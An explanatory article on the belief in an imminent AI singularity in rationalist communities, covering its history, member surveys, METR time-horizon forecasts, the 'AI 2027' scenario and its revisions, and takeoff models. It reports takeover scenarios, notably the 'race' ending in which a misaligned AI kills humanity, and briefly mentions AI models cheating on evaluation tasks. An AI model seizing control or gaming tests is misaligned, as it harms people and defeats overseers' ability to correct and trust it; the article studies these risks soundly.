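# The belief in an imminent AI singularity in online rationalist communities

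## What the belief is and who holds it

The belief that a singularity is close is common in and around the rationalist community, a movement that formed around the blogs LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten) and focuses on reasoning, probability and the risks of AI. A singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Many who expect one soon also fear that it will end human life. One prominent believer is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, quickly surpass human ability and threaten human control of the world.

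### A chain of four claims

The belief is easier to examine as a chain of claims, any of which could fail, than as a single prediction. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) stated the first three claims under the name "superintelligence perspective" and attributed them to many people who work on AI or AI safety, or who move in rationalist and effective altruist circles. The chain below adds the danger to his three claims.

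1. AI will soon automate AI research. Within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will speed up progress dramatically. The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement.
2. The loop will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world fast. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Believers expect something like a century of technological progress in ten years, or economic growth without precedent.
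4. The likely result is disaster, in the form of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Williams's statement ends with the third claim, and a person can accept everything up to that point and still expect a good outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a longer version, an "AI 2027 worldview" in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities that brings a range of risks to humanity.

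How soon AI will automate its own research, how fast the consequences will follow and how dangerous they will be are separate questions, and evidence on one often has little bearing on the others. For example, a steep trend in test scores may be a reason to expect automated research sooner, but it isn't evidence about whether a superintelligence would harm people.

The uncertainties also compound. Someone who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each later claim 80% provided the one before it comes true, should give all four together a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That is well short of conviction, but still very high for a forecast of catastrophe. The total risk from AI could be higher, because AI could cause a disaster without all four claims coming true, for example if a terrorist used a system that was far from superhuman.

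### Terms, and where people break the chain

Community members use "timelines" to mean a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone. "Short" timelines put most of the probability within a few years. The distributions are often much wider than one would guess from the slogans. In January 2026, Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", gave a distribution for the arrival of superintelligence that ran from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th. This left about one chance in ten that superintelligence would arrive after 2195 or never. For his colleague Eli Lifland, the same range ran from 2028 to 2165.

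The milestone is often AGI, artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. LessWrong's 2023 reader census included a question about AI that could do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". A February 2026 survey on existential risk used a stricter definition: AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers had adopted it. Jobs include driving, nursing and plumbing, so the survey's definition requires capable robots, unlike the census's, and a predicted date for one can't be used for the other.

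Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. People seldom specify which disasters count, or by what date, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect very different futures.

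In practice, people accept some of the four claims without accepting the others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in about 2045, and he looks forward to both, so he sees AI as coming soon and broadly safe. Fifteen years ago, rationalists commonly thought AI was dangerous but distant. Around 2011 the community's main research institute was already treating superintelligence as a grave threat, while the typical LessWrong reader who took that year's census dated the singularity to 2080. Others think AI is coming soon but will change things gradually. The economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call OpenAI's o3 model AGI when it came out in April 2025, but he expects a slow takeoff. Williams holds a similar view. He points out that each of his three claims combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and he accepts the direction but doubts the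 speed and scale.

### From hope to fear

The idea is much older than the community. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine might be the last invention people would need to make. He called the process an intelligence explosion, a term still used for recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

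Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had a similar idea as a teenager in about 1960. His 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" did the most to establish the name. When he tried to extrapolate honestly in his fiction, he ran into what he called an "opaque wall across the future", beyond which the characters were no longer human enough to write about. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in computers, singly or as large networks, or in people, through close links to machines or through biology. He also thought its arrival could threaten humanity's existence.

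Vinge relied on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec for his dates. In 1988 Moravec had estimated the computing power of a whole brain from what biologists knew about the retina. He then projected the falling price of computing forward until a machine that powerful became affordable, which put human-level AI in the 2020s. This reasoning assumes that computing power determines when human-level AI arrives. Members of the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, were still arguing over that assumption in 1998.

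The mood on such lists was mostly hopeful. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept, and the word's meaning shifted towards someone who worked to bring the event about. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a singularitarian in this later sense. In 2000 he wrote "The Singularitarian Principles", which presented the singularity as secular, possible and good for the world, and he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten it. Within about eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. He still expected superintelligence, but his research turned to how to build a "friendly" AI.

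The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and followed Yudkowsky in working on AI risks that most scientists in the field then ignored. From 2006 it ran a yearly Singularity Summit with money from the investor Peter Thiel. In December 2012 it sold the summit and its own name, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI's leaders grew more pessimistic, and by 2024 they had concluded that human extinction was the default consequence of continued AI development. They had also shifted their effort from technical research towards policy and public persuasion, including a call for an international halt to that development. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made their case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

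LessWrong grew up alongside the institute, which partly explains why a forum about clear thinking is also concerned with the end of the world. From 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on a group blog called Overcoming Bias. In February 2009, Yudkowsky moved his essays, known as the Sequences, to LessWrong. They teach probability theory and the study of cognitive bias, and people can read them without any interest in AI. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. That year, much of the community's attention moved to Slate Star Codex, a new blog by the LessWrong contributor Scott Alexander that covers medicine, politics and many other subjects.

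### Rationalists, effective altruists, safety researchers and company staff

Williams's list of believers lumps together several groups that are distinct, though they share members, housing, donors and jargon, particularly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and many decide to focus on global health or farmed animals. AI safety research is an occupation, and some of the people who do it in companies, universities and institutes have no attachment to LessWrong. Company staff build the systems, and some of the firmest believers in imminent superintelligence are engineers who work on making AI more capable rather than on safety.

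In a survey of the wider AI profession, by contrast, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their single greatest worry about AI.

A volunteer's unofficial census of readers of LessWrong, the community's central forum, provides most of the figures for the overlap. In 2024, 26% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists, 31% "sorta" did and 43% did not. For the AI alignment community, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, the shares were 24%, 29% and 47%, although alignment is the problem for which outsiders know rationalists best. About 15% of respondents worked or studied in AI, against 37% in other practical computing. In surveys of effective altruists, the share who had first heard of their movement through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to about 8% in 2020.

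### What members tell surveys

The same census has long included a question about the year of the singularity, and the answers are the best available evidence of how members' expectations have changed.

| Census | Respondents | Median year for the singularity | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 |
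| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 2032 to 2060 |

The median predicted year rose from 2067 to 2080, then fell by four decades. Even so, only about a quarter of the 2024 census respondents who named a year expected a singularity by 2032, and another quarter expected it in 2060 or later.

These numbers are only a rough guide to members' views. Respondents are self-selected, and there were only 279 in 2024, down from 3,083 in 2016. Of those 279, only 201 gave a year. People who expect no singularity had no obvious way to say so except by skipping the question, which would make the median too early. The organiser also did not define "singularity". The most recent results in the table predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so members' timelines may well be shorter now.

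In the 2023 LessWrong census, the median respondent expected AI to manage the intellectual tasks of human experts by 2030 but placed the singularity ten years later, in 2040. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put the same two questions to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and found a shorter gap, with medians of 2035 for expert-level AI and about 2038 for the singularity. About 15% of those readers expected expert-level AI by 2030 or sooner. Subtracting one median from another is a crude measure, since the median respondent may be a different person for each question. But the answers suggest that many LessWrong readers expect very capable AI within a few years without expecting everything else to follow within months.

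The census is weaker evidence on p(doom), because its nearest question covers global catastrophes caused by nuclear war or engineered plagues as well as by AI. The question traditionally defines a catastrophe as one that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Respondents in 2024 gave a median probability of 30%, with a quarter saying 10% or less and a quarter saying more than 65%.

The Astral Codex Ten survey reaches far more people. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) drew on 5,975 responses and included a question about existential risk from AI. A chart in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compared the American public's answers about AI taking jobs with the blog readers' answers about extinction, so its apparent finding that readers worry less about AI is unreliable.

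There are clearer numbers for people closer to the subject. In 2021, 44 researchers who worked on AI risk answered two differently worded questions about existential risk from AI, and *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports median answers of 20% and 30%. In the February 2026 survey on existential risk, the median among 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for an even chance of AGI, on the demanding definition about jobs, was 2033. Only 22% thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2030, though 73% did by 2035. These are small groups of people who had mostly chosen to spend their time on the danger, so high estimates are to be expected. More surprisingly, few of them appear to treat doom as the most likely outcome, and at least half of the 2026 respondents put the chance at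 25% or lower. The fourth claim, in its strong form, looks like a minority position even in these groups.

A looser worry has spread far beyond these circles, and many US adults are now concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Very few of them can have got the idea from LessWrong, which struggles to get 300 responses to its census. Their concern also doesn't amount to belief in Kokotajlo's scenario. Someone could reasonably tell a pollster that they are somewhat concerned even if they put the chance of extinction at 1%, have no date in mind and have never heard of recursive self-improvement.

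## How forecasters turn capability trends into dates

Most predictions of a near date, including Kokotajlo's, start with a trend. The forecaster picks something measurable about AI, fits a curve to its growth, decides what level counts as the milestone, extends the curve to that level, and then adjusts the resulting date for what the curve leaves out. Fitting and extending the curve are fairly routine. Choosing the measure, the milestone level and the adjustment takes judgement, so two forecasters who agree on all the data can still arrive at dates years apart.

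*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. A small rise in a test score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. To predict a date, a forecaster needs units that mean something outside the test, and the most popular candidate is human working time.

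### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this unit in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper started from the observation that AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, which made task length a natural gauge of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

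METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the human times come from. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. The AI makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

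METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it can be much shorter. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, METR's figures were about four minutes at 50% and little more than half a minute at 80%.

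A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares the models with people new to the project, such as a freelancer in their first week. An experienced employee who already knows the code would often be much quicker.

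METR initially reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 in 2025. After METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, an analysis on LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. The same analysis gave a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, namely that companies had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and couldn't keep multiplying its share of their computing budgets.

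That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Its new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. The technology journalist Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of about a working week and that the horizon was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, though, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures in minutes and hours.

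### From 16 hours to a date

METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from March 2026, at about 16 hours, the limit of what its task suite could then measure reliably. If the milestone is an AI that can complete a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which is almost seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months, and the milestone arrives in July 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it takes 49 months, and the milestone arrives in April 2030.

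One could argue for a threshold of a month instead of a year, because people can break most long projects into pieces of about that length. Kokotajlo's threshold for automating software engineering was three years until he cut it in April 2026. The table shows the same calculation for all three lengths.

| Length that counts as the milestone | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
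|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | January 2029 | March 2031 |

Setting the threshold at three years rather than a month delays the milestone by 20 months at the faster growth rate and by 36 at the slower one. With the threshold fixed at a year, switching between the two growth rates moves the milestone by 21 months. So the threshold, which nobody has a way to measure, affects the date about as much as the growth rate, which METR has measured with hundreds of tasks.

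There may be no right threshold. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, but most work that takes a person months involves colleagues, changing goals and knowledge of how an organisation runs. It isn't obvious what a 2,000-hour METR task would look like.

Errors in the current horizon have a limited effect on the forecast date, because an error of a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the faster rate shifts a date by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

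Noise in the results for a single model is a bigger problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported that METR's early 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, or nearly 15 months at the faster rate. This is a good reason to base forecasts on a long run of models rather than the newest one.

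A small change in the assumed shape of the curve can also shift the forecast date considerably. METR fits a steady exponential because that matched the data up to March 2025 better than the alternatives it tried. Some forecasters think that growth will be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, seven doublings would take 21 months, instead of 28 at a steady rate. After 40 months the horizon would become infinite, meaning that no task would be too long for the AI.

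Lengthening tasks by the same factor doesn't always make them harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after early 2024 may reflect models crossing that easy range. That can't explain all of it, because the horizon rose from about two hours in August 2025 to about a week in late 2026, roughly four doublings in 15 months, all beyond the easy range.

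Forecasters make their last adjustment by judgement, and Cotra's January 2026 prediction is an unusually clear example. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had made the forecast look much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is near the top of Cotra's original range.

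### "AI 2027" and its authors' revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned this sort of reasoning into a story in *AI 2027*. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable and expensive, while specialised coding agents are quietly changing programmers' work. OpenBrain builds huge data centres and trains a model with 200 times the computation of GPT-4. In 2027, AI takes over coding and then research, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing an AI that doesn't share human goals, and the AI eventually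 kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses and builds AI that people can oversee, and humans survive.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as its authors' central estimate. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because advanced AI can't arrive much before 2027 but could arrive decades after it. The possibility of a long delay is also why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January 2026 ranges for superintelligence extended past 2150.

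The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, has revised its forecasts several times since then. Its main milestone for most of this period was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What drove the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model with less help from AI before full automation |
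| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doubling; a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

The forecast dates first moved later. Around the end of 2025, the group published the AI Futures Model, which tracks "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A forecaster estimates the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts it into effective compute and simulates how quickly companies reach that level. Compared with the forecasts behind "AI 2027", the new model projected that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, which pushed the dates back.

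By April the forecasts were moving the other way, toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) described progress in coding agents as faster than expected. METR's new suite showed a steeper trend, and the latest models were keeping up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered from three years to one the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may well have been a sensible response to using the model, but it reflected a new judgment about what the milestone requires rather than a new measurement.

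By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had lost some faith in the time horizon. They could not say what horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and they thought the dispute about faster-than-exponential growth could produce vastly different dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work because of AI.

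The uplift method can be done by hand. Kokotajlo guessed that AI currently doubled engineers' speed, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. But estimates of the current uplift differ. A METR study gave 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was biased downward, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

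The horizon, uplift and revenue methods all produced similar dates in the full model, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But this agreement is only weak confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs to all three.

### The November revision

In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. An SAR is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines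 in the group, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The biggest cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the company's AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress about 1.7 times. In August they had thought a speed-up this large was very unlikely so soon, and even Kokotajlo had given it less than a 4% chance by November. It also came about five months earlier than in the "AI 2027" scenario. The group had lengthened its timelines at the end of 2025 largely because it expected AI to help less at this stage, and the new evidence counted against that expectation.

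They then used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic said it had automated gave late 2027. The group also went back to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-times speed-up in November. Half of those reached SAR by February 2027. The dates moved later when the group also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, because many of the fastest simulations had assumed steeper growth.

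Several of these methods use information from a single company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions. They had not worked out why their earlier model had been so wrong. The surprise is good evidence that their August forecasts were too slow, but much weaker evidence for any particular month in 2027.

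In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger widely read by rationalists, put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with the shift toward shorter timelines but worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed development. He also thought people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal progress.

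Mowshowitz reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. This was a substantial change from 2025, when Patel had argued that AGI was not right around the corner, but his date is still up to three years later than those in the AI Futures Project's fastest scenarios. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Patel that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months.

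### Naam's comparison with company data

The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks these forecasts start from the wrong numbers. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform on real research tasks inside the companies. From this data, Naam estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes for Google. He compares these with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The extrapolated horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The horizons in the original "AI 2027" scenario were more than 110 times too high for both companies.

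A gap of 33 to 41 times is a little over five doublings, so if it stayed constant, it would delay a milestone by 20 or 21 months at the faster rate. The working-year milestone would move from July 2028 to about March 2030. This may overstate the delay, because one reason to require a horizon as long as a year on tidy test problems is that real work is messier, so the threshold may already include part of the correction.

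Naam's evidence about growth is more damaging. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or "AI 2027" would predict. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled after June. If that continued, near dates based on METR's chart would keep moving later. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and METR's own trend has shown why a short run of results can mislead.

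Other evidence suggests that the models do worse on real work than on tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In METR's November update, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers could use, but the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier.

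The gap probably has something to do with how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Choosing a research direction, which an SAR would have to do well, is harder to check.

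Naam records three replies to his argument. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure for the comparison. That would affect the size of the gap, but the internal horizons would still be short. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could reconcile much of the evidence, because the AI Futures Project's November forecasts depend heavily on Anthropic, but Naam complains that the company hasn't released comparable data. The third is that some of the tasks may be impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. If more than a fifth of the short tasks that employees assign are impossible, even a perfect AI would score below 80% on them, and its measured horizon would be close to zero.

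## How AI that improves AI could speed up progress

How fast AI would progress once it automates AI research is a separate question from when that will happen. In "AI 2027", superintelligence arrives within months of AI taking over the research. The gap is short because of a feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965, in which each machine designs a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

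That conclusion also depends on how hard the improvements are to find. Smarter machines will be better at finding them, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes this objection by comparing machine design with chess, where returns diminish. If a machine's rate of improvement rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. Each machine would still build a better one, as Good expected, but without an explosion in intelligence.

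### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks or hours, which he called going "FOOM". His main reason was that an AI rewriting its own code would improve the system doing the rewriting, and no earlier process had fed so directly into itself. Evolution produced human brains, but those brains didn't then speed up evolution. Engineers have built better and better tools, but their brains are much the same as their ancestors'.

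Hanson, an economist, answered by imagining a company called UberTool, whose founders claim that their tools are so good at improving one another that the company will soon outgrow everyone else. He argued that investors would have good reason to doubt this, because people have always used tools to make tools, and the gains have spread through trade and imitation instead of piling up in one firm. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had a similar plan in the 1960s. His team invented the mouse but did not come to dominate the economy. Hanson mainly disputed the idea that one project would capture the gains. He expected AI to come from many contributions by many firms, with no project getting far ahead. He still allowed that machine minds might one day make the world economy double every few months.

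Paul Christiano took a third position in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would speed up its own development enormously, but he expected no sudden jump. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, someone will probably have built one that is fairly good at it, which companies will already be using. Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy, which normally takes a couple of decades to double. In his "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would still be far faster than any growth on record.

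Yudkowsky later pointed to the board game Go, where programs went in about two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. A better and simpler architecture was enough, without self-improvement. Christiano replies that Go was not a competitive industry, and that jumps are smaller where many companies are already working hard on the problem. Language models have so far developed more as he expected. Several companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. But Yudkowsky's claim is about a stage when AI does the research itself, so this record can't refute it.

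### A model of the loop

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. Economists have since reframed the question so that they can estimate the answer from data, and most of them concentrate on software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes feedback loops involving computer chips, but new factories take years to build, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

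The model tracks software efficiency, A, which is roughly how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Its proportional growth rate is

growth rate of A = c · S^λ · A^(−β)

where S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate others' work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

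While humans do the research, S depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, S grows in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing S with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the critical value is 1. Each doubling of A takes

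2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula with λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months.

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30 months | The pace stays constant |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | All later doublings fall before about month 55 |
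| 2.0 | 0.71 | 17 months | All later doublings fall before about month 21 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. They take only six months less when r = 1.2 than when r = 1, so an observer might struggle to tell an explosion from steady growth for the first year or two.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress, because full automation would suddenly enlarge the research workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of that workforce in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that language models produce) in a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones. In the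 model, adding these researchers speeds up progress immediately, and r determines whether progress then keeps speeding up or slows down.

The argument has spread far beyond Overcoming Bias. The people who wrote that September 2026 paper include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

### Why the infinity is not a prediction

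When r is 2, successive doublings of efficiency take 6 months, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 and so on. The infinite series adds up to 20.5 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Exponential growth can describe a population well until it runs short of food or space. Accelerating growth could likewise describe a long stretch of AI progress before some limit takes over. Even Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the singularity, doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

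Ord adds a more specific reason, based on what he calls the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the loop takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI must design and train a successor before the successor can contribute. Each generation adds a finite amount of efficiency, so efficiency can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many generations occur before then. This requires generation times to shrink rapidly towards zero.

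In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a toy model that meets this condition. In the model, the researchers are AIs that run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. But a large training run can take three months or more, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

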